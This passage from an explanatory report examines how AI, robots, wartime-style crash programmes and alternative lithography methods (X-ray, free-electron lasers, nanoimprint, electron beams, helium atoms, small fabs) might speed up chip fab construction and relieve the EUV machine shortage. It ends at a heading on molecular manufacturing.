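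Kotha added that only about 20 per cent of the data in Micron's models is public, and the rest comes from inside the company. This gives established chipmakers an advantage. TSMC can train AI on data from its existing fabs and use that AI in its next one. A company opening its first fab has no such data unless a partner shares it.

### Faster mask computation

Before a chipmaker can print a new design, it has to compute the corrected shapes on each mask. This can take 30 million hours or more of processor time for one set of masks, according to eeNews Europe. On 40,000 processors, that would take about a month. The cuLitho software moves the work to graphics processors, and 350 systems using Nvidia's H100 chips can replace 40,000 conventional systems.

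The reported gains vary widely. In joint tests, the companies that introduced the software at TSMC found it 45 times as fast for masks with curved shapes and nearly 60 times as fast for masks with only horizontal and vertical edges, according to Design And Reuse's *TSMC and Synopsys Bring Breakthrough NVIDIA Computational Lithography Platform to Production*. Samsung reports a 20-fold gain. But in June 2026, Nvidia put TSMC's improvement in cost-effectiveness or cycle time at only 20 to 50 per cent. Nvidia's comparison holds the cost of ownership constant, which may explain much of the difference, since graphics processors are expensive.

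Faster mask computation speeds up the preparation of a chip design but not the construction of the fab. A chipmaker can compute the first masks while the fab is still under construction, so this work need not be on the critical path. During the production ramp, engineers who change a mask can get the new one sooner, but wafers printed with it still take about three months to pass through the fab.

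Engineers may also use the extra speed to do more work instead of finishing earlier. Shiely expects them to attempt more as their software becomes easier to use and more efficient. With faster mask computation, for instance, they could try more corrections or use curved shapes on more layers. This might improve yield without producing the first wafers any sooner.

### Delays that come from people and institutions

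One objection is that fabs are late because of contract disputes, laws, strikes and owners who change their minds, and better schedules don't solve these problems. Intel, for example, decided to postpone its Ohio fab. Owners can also speed projects up. SK hynix moved the opening of its first Yongin cleanroom forward from May 2027 to February 2027 because customers wanted more chips. That saved three months, compared with the two months that McKinsey credits to scheduling software.

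A very capable AI planner could prevent some of these delays. It might notice that a labour agreement expires midway through hook-up and advise the owner to start talks a year earlier. If two contractors argue about who damaged a pipe, AI with complete site records could work out within hours what happened and propose a settlement. It could also compare sites and warn the owner about one where neighbours are likely to sue.

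The owner would often have good reason to pay for a quick settlement. A large fab costs more than $20 billion, according to Semiconductor Digest. If the owner has spent $20 billion and its capital costs 10 per cent a year, each month of delay costs about $167 million before counting lost sales. But owners already know that delay is expensive, so AI would have to find agreements that experienced negotiators miss. McKinsey claims much less for today's contract software, saying it can save procurement teams up to 30 per cent of the time they spend on negotiations, largely by automating drafting, review and comparison.

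Even a superhuman AI planner could not know everything that other parties keep private, and it could not shorten a waiting period fixed by law. It might also speed up one project by delaying another. For example, if it persuades a toolmaker to deliver to one fab earlier, another fab may have to wait, and the industry as a whole gains nothing.

AI is likely to help most with disputes in which delay hurts everyone, such as the argument over the damaged pipe. It would help much less when a neighbour opposes the fab altogether, or when an owner would rather wait until demand recovers.

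## Historical crash programmes and rebuilt supply chains

In an emergency, a government can remove many of the delays that owners, regulators and cautious suppliers cause. It can pay for factories in advance, promise to buy what they make and order companies to work together. If AI removed the same delays but people still did the physical work with ordinary machines, output might grow about as fast as it did in past emergencies.

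### How fast wartime production grew

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, collected figures on such emergencies for Epoch AI. They wanted to know how fast companies could make robots if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, so they looked for cases in which an outside shock forced manufacturers of complex physical goods to raise output quickly. For each case, they give the factor by which output grew each year, both before and after the shock, where a factor of 2 means that output doubles every year. The ratios and doubling times in the table are calculated from these factors.

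| Case | Yearly factor before | Yearly factor after | After ÷ before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 | 5 months |
| Small video-guided drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
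| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that shocks multiplied the yearly factor by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range covers the planes, tanks and shells but not the drones or the rubber. American rubber makers started from almost nothing, and a tiny output is easy to multiply. They still needed four years to build the industry, even with huge government funding.

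Output rose in all six cases, so including failed programmes would probably lower the range. Denain and Rivière are unsure whether their cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. Demand for a robot that replaces manual workers could be far larger than demand for tanks, but wartime governments had powers over industry that ordinary buyers lack.

EUV machines are already going through a demand shock. ASML's capacity for 2026 is about 1.5 times what it shipped in 2025, and the increases it is planning or studying would multiply capacity by 1.3 in each of the next two years. If output was flat before the boom, the wartime range would multiply it by 1.4 to 2.2 each year. Starting from 65 machines in 2026, ASML would then make between 127 and 315 in 2028, compared with 110 under its own plan. At the top of that range, chipmakers would own about 50% more machines at the end of 2028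 than under the plan.

ASML's expansion rate is therefore slightly below the wartime range. Getting near the top of that range depends on whether lithography suppliers can expand the way tank makers did.

### Converting factories

Car makers could switch to making military vehicles in the Second World War because their plants already had suitable machine tools, cranes and thousands of workers who knew how to assemble heavy machines. Converting a plant is still quicker than building one. Denain and Rivière cite Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which switched from petrol to electric cars in 8 to 10 months, while a new car plant in most Western countries takes two years or more.

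Few factories could switch to making EUV mirrors. *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a profile published by the international optics society SPIE, counts 15,000 parts in the optics that shape the light before it reaches the mask and 20,000 in the optics that project the pattern onto the wafer. A developer quoted in the profile says measurement is the key, because "everything you can measure, you can manufacture". A converted factory would need instruments that detect errors smaller than a nanometre on a curved surface, and few companies make them.

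The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon would have been the best candidates for conversion, since they dominated lithography for years. But Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in Seoul, points out in The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* that neither ever succeeded with EUV, which he says is "not a technology you can brute-force your way into."

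ASML's expansion has also been slow at times. In 2022 it was trying to raise output from 40 EUV machines a year to around 60, according to *Making EUV*, a company history (Hofman, 2022). It needed more staff and cleanroom space, but Sheila Leenders, who ran its EUV factory, said the hardest part was getting suppliers to expand. In 2025 ASML shipped 44 machines, though weak orders may explain that as much as slow suppliers do.

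Ordinary factories could switch more easily to making much of what goes into the fab building, such as pipe racks and power cabinets, than to making lithography machines. So the wartime cases are a better guide to how fast companies could build fab buildings than to how fast they could equip them with those machines.

### When robots could reach fab sites

Robots are closer to tanks than to EUV machines in how easily production can be scaled up. Their scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 of them. The entire current supply of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the 16,000 made in 2025. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged, because reducers need only micrometre accuracy and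 can be made without a cleanroom.

New robot factories would also take time to build. The fastest Chinese builders can finish one in 6 to 9 months, though 10 to 12 months is usual. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from ground-breaking to trial production in 8 months. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more.

Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027 because robots can suddenly do most manual tasks. Companies spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of full-speed production. They consider an output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 "clearly achievable" and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Their estimate is lower than the 10 to 30 million that wartime growth factors alone would give, because they also looked at actual factories and parts.

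Fab builders would need only a small share of these robots. If a fab takes 35 million hours of construction work and a robot works at a person's pace for 20 hours a day, about 4,500 robots could do the work in 13 months, the construction time Exyte gives for Taiwan. The 18 fabs that SEMI expected chipmakers to start in 2025 would need about 81,000 robots. Even if robots worked at a third of a person's pace, 243,000 would be enough. Fab owners could also outbid most other buyers, because a month's delay can cost them more than $100 million.

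Whether the robots can do the work is more uncertain than how many there are. The estimates are based on a fairly cheap robot without very dexterous hands, which is good enough for warehouses and light manufacturing. Connecting gas lines and cables to a tool in a crowded fab takes much finer handling. Tesla's current Optimus robot has around 50 actuators in each hand. If most manufacturers adopted similar hands, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers.

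If a builder gets enough capable robots at the start of 2029 and they only match the pace of Taiwanese crews, the building will be ready in early 2030. Installing and qualifying the tools takes another six to eight months before production starts to ramp up. Even if capable robots arrive as early as the end of 2027, robot-built fabs would therefore add few chips before 2031. Robots could help sooner at fabs already under construction.

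The study assumes that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers carry out the expansion. It mostly leaves out robots that build robots, which Denain and Rivière expect to shorten the timelines after the first few waves of production.

### How EUV lithography developed

ASML and its partners took more than two decades to turn EUV into a production technology. Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at NTT, presented the first EUV images in 1986 to an audience he described as "highly skeptical". American national laboratories took up the idea, and ASML started its own programme in 1997.

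Early researchers did not know which approach would work. They tried wavelengths from 4 to 40 nanometres before settling on 13.5, while others worked on printing with beams of electrons or ions. ASML made what Hofman calls an "educated bet" on EUV. In 2001 it gave a small team modest resources to build a prototype, and in 2006 it shipped the first two machines to research centres in Belgium and New York State. The New York machine produced the first full-field test chips in 2008.

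Customers then waited another 11 years for a product. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's programme, had predicted volume production for 2006, but a pre-production machine did not go to Samsung until 2010, and the first production model followed in 2013. The light source was still too weak to expose wafers at a reasonable cost. Cymer's engineers had to hit 50,000 tin droplets a second, twice each, without the machine breaking down or dirtying its mirrors. They eventually reached 250 watts, enough for 125 wafers an hour. Meanwhile, chipmakers had to develop masks, resists and design software for the new light. In 2019 Samsung released the first phone with an EUV-made chip.

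Some of this delay was organisational. A small team with modest resources, rather than a crash programme, developed the prototype, and more money in 2001 might have brought it forward by years. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research and development over 17 years, much less than one large fab costs today.

A lack of money explains less of the delay after 2012, when Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to help pay for the research. By then the companies knew what they wanted and had strong reasons to hurry. Raising the power of the EUV light source from 11 watts to between 125 and 150 watts still took about six years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*.

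### China's attempt to catch up

China is now running something much closer to a crash programme. The United States has pressed the Netherlands since 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and ASML says it has never sold one there. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The article relies largely on two unnamed people who knew about the project, and the Chinese authorities did not comment.

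The state runs the project, while the electronics company Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers across research institutes and companies. Recruiters offered experts from abroad signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Former ASML engineers work in the laboratory under false names, and the sources said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. Employees on some of Huawei's chip teams sleep on site during the working week.

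The project gets parts from old ASML machines and second-hand dealers, and uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take lithography parts apart and put them back together. A camera films each desk, and the graduates earn a bonus for every part they reassemble successfully.

The Chinese prototype is crude. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, while an ASML machine is about the size of a school bus. The team failed to match the ASML machine's size and made the prototype much larger to get more power. Its main weakness is its mirrors, because the team can't get optics like those from Zeiss.

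The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Some later coverage, including The Korea Herald's, describes 2028 as a target for mass production, which would be far more ambitious.

| Milestone | ASML and partners | China |
|---|---|---|
| Programme starts | 1997 | about 2019 |
| First complete prototype | 2006 | early 2025 |
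| First chips from a prototype | 2008 | 2028 (official goal) or 2030 |
| First production machine delivered | 2013 | no public date |
| First product on sale | 2019 | no public date |

Reuters dates ASML's first working prototype to 2001, but Hofman writes that ASML only decided to build it that year, so the table uses 2006.

China reached a prototype in about six years, compared with ASML's nine. But ASML needed only two more years to make test chips, while China expects to need three to five. ASML's prototype was probably better, since it had mirrors from Zeiss and worked well enough to send to other laboratories.

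News since then has mostly concerned individual parts of the machine. In October 2026 Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair without switching it on. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts and expects to bring the source to market in three to five years. Tom's Hardware suspects that Langdao measures the power at the plasma, before a mirror collects the light, in which case less than 15 watts would be usable.

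*На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026) reports that another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November. It is trying solid-state lasers instead of the usual carbon dioxide ones, and mirrors made of many small reflectors instead of one large one. EUVIC says engineers can already use its prototype to inspect chips for defects and to develop resists.

Ahn told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that China may be making some of these announcements to persuade the United States that its export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University added that state-funded projects have to show results and that publicity attracts more money.

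### What a copier saves

Knowing that a machine works saves a lot of exploration. Chinese engineers did not have to choose between EUV and electron beams, find the right wavelength or convince sceptics. "They aren't starting from zero," said Jeff Koch of SemiAnalysis, a former ASML engineer, in the Reuters report. They could also hire people who had already solved many of the problems.

ASML's dates give a rough idea of how much time copying could save. Its programme took 22 years to reach a product, nine before the prototype and 13 after it. If copying removed the first nine years and saved no time later, the programme would be about 1.7 times as fast (22 ÷ 13). Imitators should also save some of the later years, because they know which kind of light source eventually worked. They still have to make accurate mirrors, keep the source running for months and find suppliers that can produce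 every part in quantity.

Patel calls this last stage "production hell" and says it took ASML another five to seven years after EUV was working in the early 2010s. He expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to make many. Ahn is more pessimistic and thinks a Chinese machine for volume production is unlikely within the next decade. On either view, Chinese EUV machines would probably do little to relieve the world shortage before 2030.

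China's deep ultraviolet immersion machines are a better test of a rebuilt supply chain because they have reached production. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (The Straits Times) reports that a state-owned company in Shanghai started making them in 2026, with plans for about five that year and 20 in 2027. The planned fourfold rise is close to the factor for American rubber, and in both cases a tiny starting point makes a large multiple easier to reach. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five with ASML's 130 a year. The Chinese machines also need more testing. Patel thinks China might make around 100 deep ultraviolet machines a year by 2030, but calls any such figure "a shot in the dark".

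Huawei isolates its teams to protect secrets, so a solution that one team finds may never reach another that needs it. An advanced AI system with access to all the teams' work could pass solutions on immediately. It might also learn manual skills from the desk recordings. The Shenzhen team could then make fewer mistakes with each mirror, although, according to Zeiss, each one takes months to produce.

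## Prototypes of other ways to print chips

An EUV machine is hard to copy mainly because of its mirrors and its light source. Several companies are trying to print circuits without one or both. If one of these companies succeeded, chipmakers could add capacity without waiting for ASML.

### What a substitute has to match

Engineers describe the density of a pattern by its pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025) puts the smallest pitch that a standard EUV machine can print in one exposure at about 28 nanometres. Chipmakers are aiming for 20 to 22 nanometres in their newest processes, so they use multi-patterning, which builds up one dense layer from two or more sparser patterns.

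Successive layers also have to line up, to within about a tenth of the feature size as a rule of thumb. ASML's latest machines keep the error to about 0.9 nanometres, even when different machines print the two layers.

Defects matter more on large chips. If fatal defects fall at random, the yield is roughly

yield ≈ e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. The largest chip that fits into one standard exposure measures 26 by 33 millimetres, or 8.6 square centimetres. With 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, about 42 per cent of such chips work. With one per square centimetre, about 0.02 per cent do. D counts the defects from all layers together, so each single layer has to be far cleaner still.

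A cheaper machine lowers the cost per wafer only if it prints fast enough. An EUV machine costs about $225 million and can produce wafers worth more than $650 million a year. A machine that cost a tenth as much but printed a hundredth as many wafers would cost ten times as much per wafer.

Someone also has to make the new machine in large numbers. ASML may ship 110 EUV machines in 2028, so an inventor who can build only five substitutes at a time would hardly change the world's supply of chips.

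### X-ray lithography

X-rays have shorter wavelengths than EUV light, so they can print finer patterns. Researchers at MIT made the first working devices this way in 1972, and IBM built chips with X-rays in the 1990s. IEEE's *X-ray lithography* describes the classic method, in which the mask sits just above the wafer and casts a full-size shadow on it. Chipmakers lost interest because ordinary lithography kept improving and bright X-rays needed a huge particle accelerator.

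Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, says it has shrunk the accelerator enough to fit into a fab. It keeps the method secret, but in October 2025 it published images of test patterns with lines 12 nanometres wide at a pitch of 36 nanometres, and round holes at a pitch of 30 nanometres. The line pitch is coarser than EUV already achieves, although Substrate may not have been aiming for the smallest pitch. The gap between the ends of two lines was only 13 nanometres, which Patel and colleagues consider very good for a single exposure.

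Substrate made some of its demonstrations at US national laboratories, but Reuters could not verify the images, according to Particle News' *Substrate touts X-ray lithography breakthrough after $100 million raise*. A member of the SemiWiki forum noticed that the machine had no radiation warning signs and argued that a single printed layer was no evidence of good alignment. Substrate claims an alignment error of at most 1.6 nanometres. Patel and colleagues call this too high for the most critical layers and don't know whether it holds between machines. They still think the machine is real, because all their outside contacts told them so. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has worked with Substrate since 2022, though they say the analysts who judged the technology had no access to Substrate's confidential information.

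Substrate's cost claims need more scepticism. The company wants to cut the cost of a leading-edge wafer from an estimated $100,000 to below $10,000 by the end of the decade (van Gerven, 2025, *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC*). SemiAnalysis modelled the cost using its most favourable assumptions about the machine and found a saving of 25 per cent. Cheaper printing can't save more than that because most of a wafer's cost comes from other steps in the fab. To reach its target, Substrate would have to make those steps cheaper too, and it plans to develop a whole process and run its own fabs.

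Shorter wavelengths also make the exposure less even, because each photon carries more energy, so the same dose contains fewer photons. If a spot receives N photons on average, the typical variation from spot to spot is √N, which is a larger fraction of N when N is small. The table assumes that the resist in one small hole absorbs 400 photons of EUV light.

| Wavelength | Energy per photon | Photons in the same dose | Typical variation |
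|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 nm (EUV) | 92 eV | 400 | 5% |
| 6.5 nm | 190 eV | 194 | 7% |
| 2 nm | 620 eV | 59 | 13% |

A hole that gets too few photons may not open, and one missing hole can ruin a chip. Engineers can raise the dose, but each exposure then takes longer unless the source is brighter. X-rays can also pass through the resist and damage transistors underneath.

Substrate needs new resists, masks and optics for X-rays, and experts expect it to take at least five more years, according to 莊 in *挑戰台積電與ASML！美國新創Substrate押注X射線微影、技術成本僅High-NA EUV十分之一*. In the best case Patel and colleagues could imagine in 2025, Substrate would spend two years on the process, customers would spend a year designing chips, and the ramp would take another year, so volume production would start around the end of 2029. Howells (2026), in *Could X-ray lithography disrupt the economics of advanced chip manufacturing?*,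 thinks it could take a decade or more, as EUV did.

### Free-electron lasers

A free-electron laser would replace only the light source of an EUV machine. An accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them through a row of magnets with alternating poles. The magnets make the electrons swing from side to side and give off light. That light pushes the electrons into tiny bunches, which then radiate in step and produce a strong beam. The method uses no tin, so no tin debris dirties the mirrors.

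The American start-up xLight wants to build such lasers beside fabs, with each one supplying up to 20 lithography machines. An installation would measure about 100 by 50 metres, according to Jacobs in *Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger is back in chipmaking with an xLight deal*. Gelsinger, who chairs xLight, expects the stronger light to raise output by 30 to 40 per cent. Across 700 EUV machines, that would equal the output of 210 to 280 extra machines, without requiring more mirrors from Zeiss.

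ASML expects an even larger gain from its own light source. According to 陳, in *英特爾前執行長坐鎮！美AI新創公司想分食艾司摩爾獨佔已久的光刻機蛋糕*, the present source allows about 220 wafers an hour, and the planned 1,000-watt source should raise this to 330 around 2030, a 50 per cent increase. This may explain why, according to a JPMorgan note quoted in Tom's Hardware's *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*, ASML sees no reason to try free-electron lasers. Even more light would help less, because the stages' speed is limited and the mirrors heat up.

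The number of machines per laser is also uncertain. 陳 gives a theoretical output of about 5 kilowatts. If that is the total for one laser, 20 machines would get 250 watts each, less than half the power of ASML's present source. At 1,000 watts each, one laser could serve five machines, and 700 machines would need 140 lasers. If a laser broke down, every machine sharing it would stop unless the fab had a spare.

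xLight has not yet shown any of this on a wafer. NIST (2026) awarded it $150 million in June to build a prototype at a research centre in Albany, New York. xLight plans to start using it in 2028 and to test it with current EUV machines, according to NIST. ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, has confirmed that the two companies are working together on a demonstration but called it a long journey. Tom's Hardware expects free-electron lasers to need a decade or more to rival tin plasma in production.

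### Nanoimprint

Nanoimprint lithography works like a stamp. The machine puts tiny drops of liquid resist on the wafer, presses a patterned template into them, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and lifts the template off. It needs no EUV light or mirrors. Of the candidates to replace EUV, it is the closest to an ordinary commercial product. Canon began selling its first nanoimprint machine for chipmaking in October 2023 and shipped one to a research consortium in Texas in September 2024 (Canon 2024).

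Canon specifies an alignment error of 4 nanometres or less, more than four times that of ASML's latest machines. By the rule of thumb, this is good enough for features about 40 nanometres wide. Alignment is hard because the template touches the wafer and both can bend. Komaki describes how Canon deals with this by viewing marks on the wafer through the template and correcting the position while the template is coming down.

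Defects are the other main worry. Silicon Almanac's *Writing with light* explains that a conventional lithography machine shrinks the mask's pattern, including any flaws, to a quarter of its width. A nanoimprint template is the same size as the pattern it prints, so its flaws don't shrink. Any flaw in the template, or any particle that sticks to it, prints again in each of the roughly 91 fields on a wafer. Patsnap, a patent-data company, reports that Canon's pilot machine of 2015 and 2016 left about one defect per square centimetre, printed 15 wafers an hour and wore out a template in fewer than 100 wafers. It says a cluster of the newer machines prints 90 wafers an hour.

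The templates are becoming finer. The Japanese printing company DNP plans to mass-produce templates for the most advanced chips in 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Japan's DNP targets 2027 mass production of 1.4nm nanoimprint templates*). Finer templates improve resolution but not alignment. Simpler products, such as optical chips, may come sooner. A Chinese start-up claims it can already mass-produce them with nanoimprint, though others question the volumes and yields (Liu, 2026, *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*).

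Memory would be the most useful place to start using nanoimprint, since memory chips contain spare cells that can take over from faulty ones. By Patel's figures, memory accounts for about 900,000 of the 2 million EUV passes needed for each gigawatt of AI chips. If nanoimprint replaced all of those passes, a gigawatt would need 1.9 EUV machines instead of 3.4, so the same number of EUV machines could support nearly twice as many AI chips. At 90 wafers an hour and 90 per cent running time, 1.3 nanoimprint clusters could print the memory layers for each gigawatt. But Canon would first have to improve its alignment and convince memory makers that its defect rate is low enough.

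### Writing with electrons

An electron beam can draw a pattern directly on the wafer without a mask, and much more finely than light can. Mask makers already work this way, because they draw each mask once and a fab then copies it onto thousands of wafers. Drawing every wafer takes far too long with one beam:

time per wafer = area × share written × dose ÷ beam current

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 square centimetres. If the resist needs 100 microcoulombs of charge per square centimetre, covering the whole wafer takes 0.071 coulombs. A beam of 100 nanoamperes needs about 707,000 seconds, or roughly eight days, to deliver that charge. Matching an EUV machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour would take about 15,000 such beams. Writing only part of the area reduces the time and the number of beams in proportion.

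| Share of the wafer written | Time with one beam | Beams needed for 75 wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.2 days | 14,700 |
| 30% | 2.5 days | 4,400 |
| 10% | 20 hours | 1,500 |

Using fewer, stronger beams is difficult because electrons repel each other, which blurs a strong beam. A more sensitive resist would need less charge, but the number of electrons reaching each spot would then vary more in percentage terms. At a dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a square of 10 by 10 nanometres receives about 620 electrons, with a typical random variation of 4 per cent. At a tenth of that dose, it receives about 62, and the variation is 13 per cent.

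Controlling the beams is just as hard. If the machine draws in dots 5 nanometres wide, a wafer has 2.8 quadrillion of them. At 75 wafers an hour, the machine has 48 seconds per wafer and must process about 59 trillion dots a second. Each of 15,000 beams would have to switch on or off up to 4 billion times a second while staying in the right place. AI could help correct drifting beams or divide the pattern among them, but it would not reduce the charge the resist needs.

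Multibeam, an American company, sells machines that write chip patterns with many small electron columns working side by side. LaPedus's *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* reports that the previous model printed 80-nanometre features on 200 mm wafers and that the new one also handles 300 mm wafers. Chipmakers don't use electron writing for mainstream volume production, but it suits research, optical chips and quantum computing. Multibeam's *MBX-300* promotes the machine mainly as a way to learn faster. An engineer can test a new layout by writing it straight onto a wafer instead of ordering a mask. That could save days or weeks in a learning cycle, although the wafer would still have to go through all the other steps.

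### Helium atoms

The Norwegian start-up Lace prints with helium atoms. It gives the atoms extra energy beforehand, which they release when they hit the surface. Physicist Bodil Holst and her former student Adrià Salvador Palau founded the company in 2023. The Next Web (2026) describes a beam about 0.1 nanometres wide and features up to ten times smaller than today's.

Atoms do have a diffraction limit, although some reports say they don't. In quantum mechanics, every particle has a wavelength, so atoms spread out after passing through a narrow hole, as light does. For helium at room temperature, the wavelength is below 0.1 nanometres, which is too small to matter for any feature a chipmaker would want.

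Helium atoms have no electric charge, so electric and magnetic lenses barely affect them. A mask with holes can shape the beam instead. The edges of each hole attract passing atoms and bend their paths, so engineers have to calculate which holes will produce the pattern they want. The European Union has funded a €2.5 million project on these masks, according to RadioLocman's *Lace Lithography uses atoms to go beyond EUVL*.

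AI has apparently already helped with this calculation. Lace's investor Atomico claims that an AI algorithm made it more than 15 orders of magnitude faster. Elektroniktidningen's *Norsk elektronstråle utmanar ASML:s EUV-ljus* gives a factor of only 15, which may be a misreading of the same claim. If Atomico's figure is right, a calculation that now takes one second would previously have taken over 30 million years, so the comparison must be with a method too slow for anyone to use. Even so, a fast method could let engineers use a design they would otherwise have dismissed.

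Lace is at an earlier stage than Canon or Substrate. It is using its latest funding to move from experimental set-ups to industrial machines, which it plans to start selling in the next decade (van Gerven, 2026, *Lace snags €40M for beyond-EUV litho*). It hopes to have a test machine in a pilot fab by 2029. Finer features alone would not speed up fab construction, and chipmakers would have to redesign their transistors to benefit from them.

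### Small fabs

Another approach is to make the whole fab smaller. Japan's Minimal Fab project uses wafers only 12.5 millimetres across and machines in cabinets about 30 centimetres wide. The wafers travel between machines in sealed capsules, so the building doesn't need a cleanroom. A company can set up such a fab quickly and make small batches of simple chips.

The system is unsuitable for AI chips. It prints much coarser features than a leading-edge fab, and the largest AI chips are bigger than its wafers. It would also take 576 of these wafers to match the area of one 300 mm wafer, so matching a rate of 75 large wafers an hour would require processing 43,200 small ones an hour.

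Atomic Semi, founded by chip architect Jim Keller and hobby chipmaker Sam Zeloof, has a plan more relevant to building time. The company, now called Fab2, has moved to Texas, where it wants to mass-produce small fabs in a factory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*. It designs and builds all its own tools, including the pumps, valves and lithography machines. If the fabs were identical, workers could install and qualify each one in much the same way, and robots could repeat the same movements. Fab2 could also fix a design fault once for all later fabs.

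But to make every tool in-house, one young company has to match what ASML, Lam and many other specialists have learned over decades. A small fab would relieve the shortage of AI chips only if it printed fine enough features at a competitive cost per chip.

### AI chips without EUV

Chipmakers could also make more AI chips with older processes, which needs no new invention. A deep ultraviolet immersion machine can print lines at a pitch of roughly 80 nanometres in one exposure. A fab can halve that pitch to 40 nanometres by coating the sides of each printed line and then removing the line, which leaves two lines in place of one. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way, including Nvidia's A100 in 2020.

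Older processes use more silicon and electricity. TSMC advertised up to 1.8 times the density and 30 per cent less power for its 5-nanometre process compared with 7, and up to 1.7 times the density and 30 per cent less power for 3 nanometres compared with 5. Multiplied together, these figures mean a 7-nanometre chip needs about three times the area and twice the energy of a 3-nanometre chip for the same work. Matching the computing power of one gigawatt of Rubin chips would take about 165,000 7-nanometre wafers instead of 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, and two gigawatts of electricity instead of one.

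Actual products show a similar difference. Nvidia's H100, which TSMC makes with EUV, does about 3.2 times as many 16-bit calculations per square millimetre as the A100 and 1.8 times as many per watt. Some of that improvement comes from better design, which AI might also bring to chips made with the older process.

Moving the processors to 7 nanometres would cut the number of EUV machines needed for the same computing from 3.4 to about 1.5, nearly all of them for memory. But it would require many more immersion machines, etching tools and cleanrooms. It therefore makes most sense where 7-nanometre fabs already exist and have spare capacity, or where a country can't buy EUV machines at all.

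New etching methods could reduce the penalty. The Swedish company AlixLabs uses etching to split each line on the wafer in two without another exposure. IO+'s *AlixLabs wins €2.5 million EIC grant for chipmaking innovation* (2026) reports that, in tests with the Belgian research centre imec, this reduced the pitch from 50 nanometres to 25, slightly finer than one standard EUV exposure can print. These were regular test lines on 300 mm wafers, but real chips also need precisely placed breaks and holes.

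### From a prototype to a production machine

AI could speed up the invention of a new machine considerably. It could search through thousands of magnet layouts, electron lenses or mask shapes in simulation so that engineers build only the best few. It could also tune an accelerator during operation. Canon already uses computation to reduce the number of learning cycles in nanoimprint, according to Komaki. These tasks have clear goals and fairly well-understood physics, so simulation should work better for them than for a plasma in an etching chamber.

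After the prototype, the work becomes slower and more physical. Chemists have to develop a resist that reacts to the new beam, and suppliers have to make it pure enough. Mask makers need ways to find and repair flaws that the new method would print. In *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography*, Resnick (2026) was still asking measurement specialists for suitable methods two and a half years after Canon brought its nanoimprint machine to market. Then a chipmaker has to run thousands of wafers to learn how often the machine fails and which defects it causes.

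Making the machine in volume takes more years. If a company delivered five production machines in 2030 and doubled its output every year, it would make 80 in 2034, for a total of 155. Chipmakers would probably own well over 700 EUV machines by the end of that year. If the company quadrupled its output every year instead, it would make 320 in 2033, for a total of 425. The Chinese maker of immersion machines hopes to quadruple its output once, from five to 20, and going from 80 to 320 would be much harder.

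A company could grow faster if its machine used parts that many factories can already make. This is a good reason to prefer a slightly worse design that is easy to manufacture, and AI could include ease of manufacture in its search from the start. Nanoimprint has an advantage here because it avoids the most difficult optics. If every fab needed an accelerator, companies could end up waiting for magnets, radio-frequency equipment and people who know how to run them instead of mirrors.

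Even with a better printing machine, crews would still have to build most of the fab, including the cleanroom, and connect the tools for deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection. A free-electron laser would add another large building with radiation shielding. Lithography also can't correct every fault from other steps. For example, heating can distort a wafer unevenly, and etching can roughen a perfectly printed line.

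However, the ramp could be shorter if single exposures replaced multi-patterning. Removing 15 of the 70 lithography passes would cut a wafer's time in the fab from 88 days to about 69. In the earlier example of six learning cycles with two weeks of analysis each, this would shorten the ramp from 612 days to 498, making it 1.23 times as fast.

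## Theoretical arguments for bypassing chip factories with molecular manufacturing

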